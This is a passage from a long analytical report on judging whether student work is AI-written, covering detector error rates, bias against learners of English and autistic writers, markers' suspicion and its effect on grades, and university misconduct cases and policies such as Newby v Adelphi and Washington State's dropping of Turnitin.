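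Garland argues that the numbers are plausible, partly because seven detectors tested by Liang and colleagues in 2023 wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. But a high false positive rate doesn't show that the essays were close to AI output, because a poor detector also makes errors on texts that a better one could tell apart. Garland warns elsewhere in the paper that a classifier may fail to separate two groups of texts because of its own flaws.

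Garland also wrongly treats estimates of the distance between AI text and human text as a whole as an upper limit on the distance for individual students in the close group. Pooling can make writers look closer to AI than any of them is. Suppose a model opens half its essays with a question and half with a definition, one student always opens with a question, and another always opens with a definition. Judged by openings alone, the two students' combined essays are at a distance of 0 from the model's, but each student's essays are at a distance of 0.5. A remark in Garland's appendix gives the correct rule, that the pooled distance can't be greater than the average individual distance.

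The results of November 2026 count against the example more directly. Rearranged, Garland's formula limits the share of close writers to at most *f* / (*t* − δ). Even if Carbon's true false positive rate is 0.05%, writers within 0.05 of AI output wrote at most about 1 in 1,800 of the human texts. If they had written 10%, Carbon would have wrongly flagged about 890 of the 9,687 texts, but it flagged one. The collection includes roughly 650 essays by learners of English, the group Garland worries about most. If a tenth of those learners had written that much like a model, Carbon should have flagged at least 60 of their essays.

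This calculation assumes that Carbon would have caught AI-written answers to the learners' questions as often as it caught AI texts in general, which can't be checked because the collection has no AI-written answers. The result also applies only to AI text generated the way the researchers generated it. A student can ask a model to imitate a learner, which would make the AI text more like learners' own writing. Under the bound, a detector must then either flag more learners or miss more of the imitations. When Epoch AI tested detectors on imitations of particular authors, they mostly did the latter.

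### Short and tightly specified answers

Cutting a text down can't increase the distance between human and AI writing, and usually reduces it. The November test found few writers close to AI, but it used full-length documents, so it is weak evidence about short answers. Suppose a question asks for a definition, and 60% of students and 60% of AI answers give the same textbook sentence. The two sources then overlap by at least 60%, so the distance is at most 0.4. A judge who wrongly flags 1% of honest students can therefore catch at most 41% of the AI-written answers.

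Detectors also did worse on short passages in tests on real texts. *Assessing LLM Text Detection in Educational Contexts* (Gehring and Paaßen, 2025) tested detectors on student and AI essays cut to between 50 and 250 words. Two of the detectors did well on anything longer than 100 words, but their scores fell steeply at 50. According to the business school Chicago Booth, the three commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas audited also lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

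Garland expects the same difficulty with longer tasks that give both students and models few ways to answer, such as summarising an article in 500 words. That is reasonable, but the effect may be modest. The three teachers in Iowa judged summaries of a newspaper article, half of them AI-written, and were right 82% of the time. An accuracy of 82% on an even split implies a distance of at least 2 × 0.82 − 1, or 0.64. Three teachers give only a rough estimate, but it suggests that for most of their students the distance was far above 0.05.

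A university can avoid estimating distances. Garland recommends collecting work that students are known to have written themselves, dividing it by type of student and type of task, and counting how often the detector flags work from each group. The samples need to be large. Even if the detector flagged none of 300 answers from one group, its false positive rate for that group could still be about 1%.

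### Answers written with permitted help

All these rates also depend on who counts as innocent. Where the rules let students polish their own writing with AI, flagging a polished essay as cheating is a false accusation.

Gehring and Paaßen measured how much harder this makes the task, using essays by GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70b. The figures are the chance that a detector scores a fully generated essay higher than one of the student essays.

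| Student essays used for comparison | Best detector | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 98% | 95% |
| Language corrected by a model | 93% | 73% |
| Rewritten by a model | 87% | 67% |

The trained classifier may have done worse than the best detector on polished essays because it wasn't trained on any. Newer software is far better at telling untouched essays from AI-written ones, but Carbon still flagged 81% of human-written texts that a model had reworded or edited.

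Suppose a university allows such polishing and 30% of its honest students use it. If Carbon flagged the polished essays at the same 81% rate, its false positive rate would be about 24%, compared with 0.01% when no honest student used AI. If 10% of students cheated, about 69% of those flagged would have kept to the rules.

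## Who is harmed when the judgement is wrong?

Wrongly suspecting an honest student can harm that student, and missing an AI-written answer can harm honest students who score lower than it. Both harms affect some students more than others. Early detectors were far more likely to flag learners of English, and some later ones still are, though the best current software seems to have largely overcome the problem. People's suspicions are harder to check, and a student can lose marks because of them without being accused.

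### Learners of English

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors in spring 2023 on 91 essays for the TOEFL English test, from a Chinese educational forum, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 were not flagged by any detector.

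Those 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, so the researchers tried changing the vocabulary. When ChatGPT enriched the wording of the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%. When it simplified the wording of the American essays, the share rose from about 5% to 57%. The detectors apparently flagged plain wording, so a learner could reduce the risk of being flagged by using AI to enrich their vocabulary.

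Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model. Their two groups also differed in more than language, since one wrote for an English test and the other were schoolchildren doing different tasks. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, criticises researchers for considering only who the writers are when they look for unfairness, although the conditions people write under may explain the difference.

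An invisible character in text files can make a detector look biased against a group. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a detector that wrongly flagged 28% of essays by Czech children and 48% of essays by foreign learners of Czech. The children's rate was lower because their files contained a special kind of space. With ordinary spaces, the detector flagged about 58% of the children's essays.

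The testing organisation ETS responded to Liang and colleagues with a study of a larger collection of essays from the GRE, its graduate admissions test. ETS researcher Yang Jiang reports that detectors built for these essays were nearly 100% accurate, and Schnell notes that the study found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Hao, who also worked on the study, concludes that a carefully developed detector need not be biased. But ETS trained its detectors on the kind of essay they would be used to check, and a university buying a general product can't assume that the product was trained on essays like its students'.

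Turnitin also defended its own product in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners* (Adamson, 2023), which summarised the company's tests. However, *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin did find a significant difference in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, as many exam answers are.

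Al Ali and colleagues later ran Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the essays that Liang and colleagues had used. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL error rate is much lower than the 2023 average but still far too high for a misconduct case. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to perplexity, so something else about the TOEFL essays must have triggered the flags.

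The same detector showed no consistent bias in Czech. It flagged 2% of the learners' essays and 1% of the native children's. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of the learners and one of 29 native speakers. Learners wrote less predictable Czech than native speakers did, because their grammatical errors raised perplexity more than their limited vocabulary lowered it. Results for learners of English therefore may not hold for learners of other languages.

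*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays. According to Pindrop, which employs the researchers, most detectors flagged English learners more often than native speakers, but the difference was usually small and varied between detectors.

The best current software does better still. When Desai and colleagues had general-purpose language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote each text, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one human text, in a collection that included roughly 650 essays by learners. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined applications to an American master's programme. Among people who applied before ChatGPT was available, each of whom submitted about five essays, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of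 applicants and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The study found no evidence that GPTZero was more likely to wrongly flag international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

Much higher figures still circulate. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, reports median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. That ratio describes the detectors in those experiments, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a detector that hardly ever flags either group.

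*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that some bias is unavoidable because detectors largely measure how typical a text sounds, so people whose writing sounds typical will always score high. The accuracy of the newest software suggests that any such bias can be very small for ordinary essays.

Learners who use ChatGPT to improve their vocabulary may now be flagged for it, although in 2023 doing so protected them from being flagged. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment in which a detector classified 97% to 100% of researchers' original letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished them. Where the rules permit this kind of help, the learners most likely to need it are also most at risk of a false accusation.

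### Edited manuscripts and autistic writers

Students can also get language help from a human editor. In *Style as a Confound* (August 2026), Park, Jeong and Kim compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after native speakers edited them. The documents, which included academic papers and admissions essays, came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. Wordvice forbade its editors to rewrite text with AI.

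Comparing two versions of the same document keeps the writer and topic constant, which Liang and colleagues could not do. These are the shares of documents from 2018 to 2022 that six of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
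| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made documents score as more AI-like on Fast-DetectGPT and less AI-like on MAGE. Heavier editing had a larger effect. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. Paying for legitimate editing could therefore make a student less likely to be wrongly flagged by one detector and more likely to be wrongly flagged by another.

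The range from 0% to 100% is less meaningful than it looks because Park and colleagues flagged any score above 0.5 on a common scale, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. Log-rank gave the unedited documents an average of 0.98, so the threshold was far too low to be useful. Binoculars might have flagged almost nothing because its threshold was too high. The collection had no AI-written documents to show how many it would catch, and no native writers to show whether the detectors treat them better. All 13 detectors are freely available, and the results don't carry over to the commercial products that universities buy.

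In a July 2026 study of autistic writing, Chambers and Kelley ran the 2019 OpenAI detector on about 60,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums for autistic people and 12 general forums. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums as AI-written, and 1.5% of posts from the general forums. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. After adjusting for features such as sentence length, they found that the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the likely autistic writers.

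One old detector did treat the two sets of posts differently, but the difference was only about five posts in every thousand. Some people in each group probably belonged in the other, and the forums discussed different subjects. The posts by likely autistic writers didn't have lower perplexity, so the usual explanation for bias against learners doesn't fit. OpenAI built the detector to recognise GPT-2, so its results are no guide to current software. It flagged under 2% of these posts but 93% of the manuscripts in the editing study, so a false positive rate can depend heavily on the kind of writing or the way researchers run the detector.

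Autistic writers may have as much to fear from human judges as from detection software. Chambers and Kelley mention a professor who was falsely accused of using AI and thought being autistic was the reason. They also found that one admissions officer's list of signs of AI closely resembled descriptions of autistic storytelling.

### Whom do people suspect?

When a marker suspects a student of using AI, the marker may be reacting to the name on the essay as well as the wording. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested this in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, using members of the American public instead of teachers. Participants read press releases attributed to invented freelance writers, each with a name and photograph, and said whether each text was AI-generated. People had written all the texts, but the researchers had added long words and wordy sentences to half of them to arouse suspicion.

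| Groups compared | Share suspected in the first group | Share suspected in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% | 35.3% |
| White and Black men | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| East Asian and white men | 42.0% | 35.1% |

The difference between men and women was statistically significant and came almost entirely from the texts with added long words. The difference between white and Black writers could easily be due to chance. East Asian writers attracted more suspicion in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style. Each group had only two names, so a participant's reaction to "Brett" or "Graham" could have affected the result.

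These findings suggest that identity can influence suspicion, but they don't show which students a teacher would suspect. The pattern was different in a survey of American teenagers cited by Chambers and Kelley. One in ten said they had been falsely accused of using AI, and the share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. The survey relied on the teenagers' own reports and didn't separate teachers' suspicions from detectors' errors.

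Anonymous marking would remove any bias that depends on a name or face. It can't help students whose writing style makes markers suspicious, and it prevents a marker from recognising that an odd style is normal for a particular student.

*Beyond Detection: Designing AI-Resilient Assessments* (Akbar, 2025) describes a study in which male students, younger students and those with weaker earlier qualifications were more likely to have work flagged. Nobody established how many of those flags were wrong, and these students may have used AI more or hidden it less well.

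### Does suspicion lower marks?

Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to a programme that banned AI-written essays from 2023 but did not check for them. By 2025, GPTZero classified at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones). GPTZero gave the researchers free use of its software, but a check with Pangram produced similar results.

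In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Most of that could have been because AI users had weaker applications in other ways. To account for this, the researchers used about 400 facts from the application files to train one model to predict how many AI-written essays each applicant would submit and another to predict who would get in. Applicants who submitted more AI-written essays than predicted were also admitted less often than predicted, by 1.5 percentage points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the average AI user.

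AI-written essays were also better on average, which should have helped the applicants who submitted them. Among applicants with essays of similar quality, the estimated penalty rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the average user. The 400 facts may still leave out something that mattered to the admissions staff, so these figures can't prove that AI use caused the rejections.

To find out what the staff were reacting to, Isley and colleagues gave five of them up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The staff rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, both on six-point scales. They could tell the two kinds apart about as well as the teachers in Waltzer's paired test, with an area under the curve of 0.70.

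Each step a reader moved towards "very likely AI" went with a drop of about 0.11 points in the quality rating, even among essays that a language model had judged equally good. GPTZero's classification of the essay made no clear difference after accounting for the reader's suspicion. Readers therefore seem to have marked essays down because they suspected AI had written them. About a third of the essays they leaned towards calling AI-written were human-written according to GPTZero, and those honest applicants would have been marked down by the same amount.

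Another possible explanation is that a reader who finds an essay empty may give it a low rating and suspect AI for the same reason, without the suspicion affecting the rating. The language model's scores can't fully rule this out because they only partly matched the staff's idea of quality. Kadoma and colleagues have the same difficulty because they measured suspicion rather than controlling it. In their experiments, the likelihood of hiring a freelancer fell from about 75 out of 100 to 40 as suspicion increased.

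In an experiment reported in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), researchers told readers that all the synopses in a set were AI-written, although people had written half. These readers scored both halves lower for readability and understandability than readers who knew nothing about who wrote them. The false label is probably why the human half scored lower. The researchers also report a "wow" effect, in which some readers were impressed by what they took for a machine's work. A marker who thinks a student has cheated is unlikely to be impressed in this way.

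Readers can also think less of a writer they believe used AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who learned that AI had done more of the writing were more likely to doubt the writer's expertise and effort. Readers who knew more about AI reacted less strongly. If markers behave similarly, how much a false suspicion harms a student will depend partly on who marks the essay.

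These experiments used admissions essays, press releases and creative writing, so the size of the effect in coursework is unknown. But a deduction made without telling the student why would be particularly hard to challenge. Unlike someone accused of misconduct, a student who gets 58 instead of 62 may never learn that the marker suspected AI.

### When AI-written work goes unnoticed

When markers miss AI-written work, honest students can end up ranked below those who cheated, as might have happened at Reading, where the AI scripts usually got higher marks. How much a cheating student gains depends on how well they would have done alone. In the Durham physics test, Yeadon and colleagues found that AI essays averaged 65.7 and students' essays 66.9. They estimated that a random AI essay had an 81% chance of reaching 60, the mark needed for an upper second-class grade. Submitting one would probably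 help a student heading for 50 but lower the mark of one heading for 75.

Whether an honest student loses anything when a classmate cheats depends on how the marks are used. Under a fixed standard, an essay worth 58 still gets 58. But if the top 20 students in a class get a scholarship, and ten weaker students use AI to reach the top 20, ten others lose their places. Even without a formal ranking, employers and graduate schools compare applicants' grades.

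Students who do their own writing may also feel pressure to use AI. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) cites research in which university applicants felt they had to use AI because they thought others were using it. They may be mistaken about the advantage. In the admissions study, AI improved the essays, but applicants who submitted them were admitted less often than similar applicants.

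Unequal access to better tools can widen the differences. In the algorithms course at ETH Zurich, o1-preview passed both exams and GPT-4o failed both. If only some students can afford the stronger model, marks may depend on who can pay for it. Students also need to know what the tools can do, and *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* cites evidence that awareness and understanding of ChatGPT vary with gender and ethnicity.

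Detection may add to inequality by catching mainly students who use AI badly. A student who pastes in a free chatbot's answer is easier to catch than one who edits it carefully or pays for a tool that disguises it. Honest students would benefit if fewer people cheated successfully, but those who still did could be the ones who already had more money or skill.

### Choosing between the harms

A stricter threshold for accusations protects some honest students from being wrongly accused, but leaves others outscored by students whose AI use goes undetected. The earlier bell-curve model gives the size of this trade-off for a marker as good as the teachers in the paired test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are AI-written.

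| False positive rate | Honest students accused | AI-written answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 94 |
| 5% | 45 | 82 |
| 20% | 180 | 54 |

Moving from the first row to the second means accusing three more honest students for every extra AI-written answer caught, and moving from the second to the third means accusing nearly five for each. A false accusation can threaten a student's degree, while one missed answer usually does each classmate little harm, so there is a good case for the strict threshold. But that threshold misses almost all the AI-written work, and the students who score lower than that work can't complain because they don't know AI wrote it.

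A more accurate judge can reduce both harms. A model such as Gemini 4 Carbon misses little unedited AI text even at a very low false positive rate, which makes choosing between them fairly easy. With weaker software, a strict limit on false positives can make detection almost useless. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites an audit of four detectors in which only one could still detect AI text when the false positive rate had to stay below 0.5%.

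The choice becomes harder when one group's honest writing looks more suspicious. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge is as good as the expert readers of articles, with a *d′* of 2.6, and that learners' essays seem half a standard deviation more suspicious than other students'. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of other students will wrongly flag 3.4% of learners and catch 61% of AI-written essays. Raising it until only 1% of learners are wrongly flagged cuts the share of AI-written essays caught to 41%. Garland's bound implies the same kind of trade-off for any group that writes like a model.

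The university could use the higher threshold only for learners, though it would then have to decide who counts as one. This would better protect honest learners from false accusations, but learners who submit AI-written essays would be less likely to get caught than other students who do so.

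## What counts as proof in a misconduct case?

A university usually has to show only that a student more likely than not broke the rules. A detector's score alone often fails to meet even that standard. When students lost their cases, the panel generally had other evidence from the student, such as an invented reference, an admission, or contradictory explanations.

### A source the panel can look at

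In a plagiarism case, the panel can usually compare two texts. The University of Toronto Tribunal's *Case No. 1601* concerned a statistics assignment from July 2022, for which students had to write computer code on their own. After whistleblowers told the instructor by email that online tutoring services were supplying answers, the instructor used tables to compare one student's code with the online version. The panel found the two virtually identical, including the variables and a piece of syntax the course hadn't taught. In the same tribunal's *Case No. 1590*, text-matching software found passages in a term paper that were identical or nearly identical to text on several websites, and the instructor confirmed the matches.

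When an instructor alleges copying, a panel member who doubts the instructor's judgment can compare the student's essay with the source and decide. An essay written by a language model seldom has a source to compare it with, and any record of the conversation with the model is normally in the student's account. The panel therefore gets an opinion about style or a score from a program, with nothing to check either against.

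Some markers give a chatbot the exam question and compare its answer with the student's. A match is weaker evidence than a copied passage, since competent answers to a narrow question tend to be similar. The comparison would be more informative if the marker also checked how closely other students' answers matched the chatbot's.

### More likely than not

Toronto Metropolitan University's guide *How Decisions are Made When There is a Suspicion of Academic Misconduct* (2022) requires the university to show a probability greater than 50% that the student broke the policy. This is the usual standard of proof, which lawyers call the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, a preponderance of the evidence. A student suspended for five years by the University of Toronto argued that the university's code required "clear and convincing" proof, but lost the appeal.

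The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, starts from the same standard. Its *Casework note* on AI adds that students do not have to disprove the accusation.

This is a low standard for a finding that can end a degree. If panels found 100 students guilty, each with a 51% probability of guilt, about 49 of them would be innocent.

A marker's opinion may not establish even a 51% chance that an answer is AI-written. If markers made errors at the same rates as the lecturers who judged German thesis excerpts, most of their accusations would be wrong in a class where 10% of answers are AI-written. A flag from the best current software could in principle meet the standard alone, but the panel would need to know that the university's own program is as accurate on similar work. Even then, the score would not show whether the student had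 permission to use AI.

Nor do an opinion and a score count as two independent pieces of evidence if the marker saw the score first.

### Newby v Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted an essay for a course on world civilisation. Newby is autistic, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. Judge Randy Sue Marber writes in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) that the professor gave the essay zero, met Newby three days later and reported him the same day.

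The professor's report relied on Turnitin's detector, which had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. According to Newsday, the university also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. The professor had asked Newby about Grammarly, which can correct grammar or generate text. Newby says he denied using it to write the essay. According to the professor, Newby said that AI had not fabricated the essay but that he "did use grammarly". Both accounts could be true if Newby used Grammarly only for corrections.

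Newby replied with results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which his parents had run. Both gave a 0% chance that AI had written the essay. These results prove little by themselves, because a detector that misses a lot of AI text also gives a lot of 0% scores, but they gave Adelphi a reason to question the 100% result. Marber mentions no drafts, notes or statement from the tutor, any of which might have shown how Newby wrote the essay.

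About two weeks after the report, Adelphi's academic integrity officer wrote that the professor had found Newby responsible, and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor was surprised and told Newby by email that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision. The system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence good enough.

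In cases like this, New York courts decide only whether a university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance, so it was not Marber's task to decide who wrote the essay. Marber found that Adelphi had done both. Its code of conduct promised an adviser of the student's choice, but Newby had not had one. The code also required findings to rest on a preponderance of the relevant information, but the officer had not considered the two detector results. The same officer issued the decision and ruled on the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless. Marber rejected Adelphi's argument that the code did not govern academic integrity cases.

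On 28 January 2026 Marber annulled the finding, cancelled the workshop and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Newby had also asked for his tuition fees back but did not get them.

CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby had not used AI, but Marber made no such finding. Marber called the accusation baseless mainly on the grounds that the professor's email undermined it. But in the passages Marber quotes, the professor complains about the procedure and never says he has changed his mind about the essay. The judgment is therefore a better guide to running a fair hearing than to how much a 100% score proves. The result was also unusual. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) points out that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn misconduct decisions.

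### Cases that students lost

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, had a much fuller hearing and lost. His exam in August 2024 allowed class materials but not AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that a committee of four graders became suspicious, and one of them gave the questions to an AI program and got similar answers. At the hearing, Yang had an advocate, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses.

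The panel unanimously concluded that Yang had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing and did not rely on a detector. It also cited irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled that substantial evidence supported the panel's finding and that Yang had received months of notice.

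The graders' ability to recognize AI writing is the most doubtful part of that evidence, given how often teachers and lecturers were wrong in experiments. The panel could see the irrelevant sources and missing citations for itself, though a hurried student can produce both without AI. Inconsistent testimony is a reason to disbelieve someone's account and may decide a case when other evidence already points to AI. But it doesn't show that a model wrote the answer, since nervous people also contradict themselves.

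Minnesota won its case after imposing the heaviest penalty available, while Adelphi lost after requiring only a workshop. The OIA considers it good practice to educate rather than punish students for minor or first offences, but a lighter penalty may not justify a lighter procedure, because the finding can count heavily against the student later. Newby's parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News.

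In another case, the argument was over the school's rules. Two pupils at Hingham High School in Massachusetts were allowed to use AI to find topics and sources for a history project, but they pasted in AI text, including citations to books that don't exist, according to the court order quoted in Libertarian Guide's *Court Refuses to Set Aside Discipline of Student for Submitting AI-Generated Assignment*. One pupil's parents argued that the school's policies did not explicitly forbid AI, Gizmodo's *Judge Rules in Favor of School That Gave Student a Bad Grade* reports. In November 2024 a federal judge refused to order the school to change the pupil's record. The judge thought the wholesale copying showed that the pupil knew this use was not allowed. The ruling was preliminary, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case*.

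Yale University suspended a business student for a year before it had ruled on whether he had used AI. The student had handed in an exam as a PDF, and Yale wanted the file he had written it in. By Yale's account in Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*, he ignored repeated requests for months and produced the file only on the day of his hearing. The committee punished him for not being forthcoming. Withholding a file deprives the panel of evidence that could point either way, and a university can treat it as an offence in itself, but it doesn't show that a model wrote the exam. Steele (2025) reports in *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* that in November 2025 a judge was still considering Yale's request to dismiss the student's lawsuit.

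### What each kind of evidence proves

Few students go to court, so complaints bodies give a better view of ordinary cases. The OIA considers whether a university followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision. In July 2025 it published anonymous case summaries, which show how much it thinks different kinds of evidence can prove.

An admission is the strongest proof, because the student knows what happened. In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a student told examiners during a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work, that AI had helped write their dissertation. The student had not declared this on the form provided, and the university's policy clearly treated unreferenced AI use as misconduct. The student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the OIA let the mark of zero stand. In South Africa, Stellenbosch University's *Central Disciplinary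 Committee outcome* (2026) reports that a student pleaded guilty to improper use of AI in a PhD dissertation.

But an admission proves only what the student admitted. In another case, a university claimed that an international student had confessed to using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA read the full transcript of the viva and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. It recommended that the university reconsider the accusation. The university's panel had also found that another person gave the student more help than the proofreading policy allowed, and the OIA accepted that finding because the evidence supported it.

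If a student can't explain their essay, the panel knows that they don't understand it now, but not why. A model or another person may have written it, or the student may have forgotten it. One university gave an international student zero after a poor viva, although the student said a long delay had affected their memory. The OIA upheld the complaint. The examiners had asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked on the assignment, and the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand. A good viva doesn't prove that a student wrote the essay either, because someone can study an AI-written essay well enough to discuss it.

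An invented reference proves that the cited work doesn't exist, and suggests that the student never read it. One university treated such references as a strong sign of AI use and failed a postgraduate student. The student blamed poor record-keeping across many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why it was not persuaded, and the university offered to reconsider. The student's explanation would be plausible if each false reference resembled one of the real sources.

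Drafts and notes are the most useful evidence for an honest student, because they show the answer developing. An autistic student accused of using AI for large parts of an essay gave the panel their plans and notes. The panel compared the essay with the student's earlier work and found the student guilty, but did not show them everything it had relied on. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, concluding that the panel had not properly considered their evidence. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

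Drafts can also count against a student. Suppose a student claims to have written an essay over two weeks, but the file's history shows 1,500 finished words pasted in at once on the last evening. That contradicts the claim and suggests the text came from elsewhere, possibly a chatbot, a friend or another of the student's own files. The OIA therefore advises universities to explain what they think a file's metadata shows and let the student respond.

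These summaries don't show how often panels reach the wrong decision, because only students who lose complain. The OIA still receives few complaints about AI, and *System under strain highlighted*, on its work in 2025, reports that they had not grown rapidly. Mild penalties may be one reason for the low number, since a student sent on a course has less cause to complain than one who has failed a module.

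### Universities that dropped detectors, and some that kept them

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. The university had run 148,547 assessments through the detector in autumn 2024. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), the vice provost's memo to instructors, estimates that at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them as AI-written.

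That figure is calculated from a disputed rate and is not a count of students shown to be innocent. The calculation also treats every assessment as human-written, which matters little unless a large share were not. At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 0.01%, the same assessments would produce about 15 false flags.

The memo also reports that 33% of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because no other evidence supported the detector's result. The university did not allow a detector to be the only evidence, so the boards had to clear these students whether or not they had used AI, and the figure doesn't show how many were innocent. It does show that many instructors were sending in cases that could not succeed and putting students through unnecessary hearings.

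Davis also argues that a marker's suspicion isn't enough for a misconduct finding. Citing the experiment in which frequent AI users judged articles, Davis points out that even expert readers can wrongly flag 4% or more of human work. Ordinary markers have done much worse than those readers, so a university that banned detectors but accepted markers' opinions as proof could end up with worse evidence than before.

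Some staff wanted to keep the detector for a different purpose. They explain in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* that flags had prompted them to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing or look for firmer evidence. They objected that the university was cancelling the software largely because of a use it had already banned, and asked for the data behind its claim that false accusations were causing growing distress. Davis replied that most similar universities don't use detectors, because of false positives and the complaints that follow.

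The memo names six other American universities that have banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt switched it off in August 2023 after estimating that it could have mislabelled about 750 of 75,000 papers. *Detectors Out* also quotes Cornell's view that detection is unlikely to be a workable solution. In Davison's article *Why universities are turning off the 'AI polygraph'* (2026), Mario Landman of the South African private education group Advtech gives due process and bias against second-language writers as reasons for switching detectors off. The article's evidence of bias is Liang and colleagues' 2023 test of early detectors.

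San José State University has kept Turnitin. Under its *Academic Integrity Policy*, staff may use only detectors the university has approved and must treat the results with great caution. One clear advantage of limiting the choice is that a suspicious lecturer can't try one program after another until one gives a high score.

Turnitin itself warns that its detector should not be the sole basis for action against a student, so both camps agree on that. They disagree about whether a score is enough reason to start an investigation. A flag may lead a marker to check references they would otherwise have accepted, but it may also make an ordinary essay look suspicious. At Washington State, instructors could see the score but students could not, so a student had no chance to explain before the instructor became suspicious.

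These rules don't protect a student whose case never reaches a panel. Toronto Metropolitan University's ombudsperson found that some instructors had penalised students without reporting their suspicions to the academic integrity office, according to the student newspaper The Eyeopener (2026). The university's standard of proof applied to those students too, but nobody had checked whether the evidence met it.

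## Can assessments be designed so that markers need not guess?

Assessments can largely be designed so that markers need not guess. A university can supervise the writing so that AI has no part in it, or question students about work they did elsewhere and base the marks on their answers. Neither method tests everything a good essay tests, and both usually take more staff time.

England's regulator, the Office for Students, now wants many more assessments designed so that markers need not guess. Between June and September 2026, it and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, talked to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) reports that some described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes with a language model and got marks similar to those of students who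 had worked unaided. The two bodies concluded that it is usually impossible to prove whether a student has kept to a university's AI rules.

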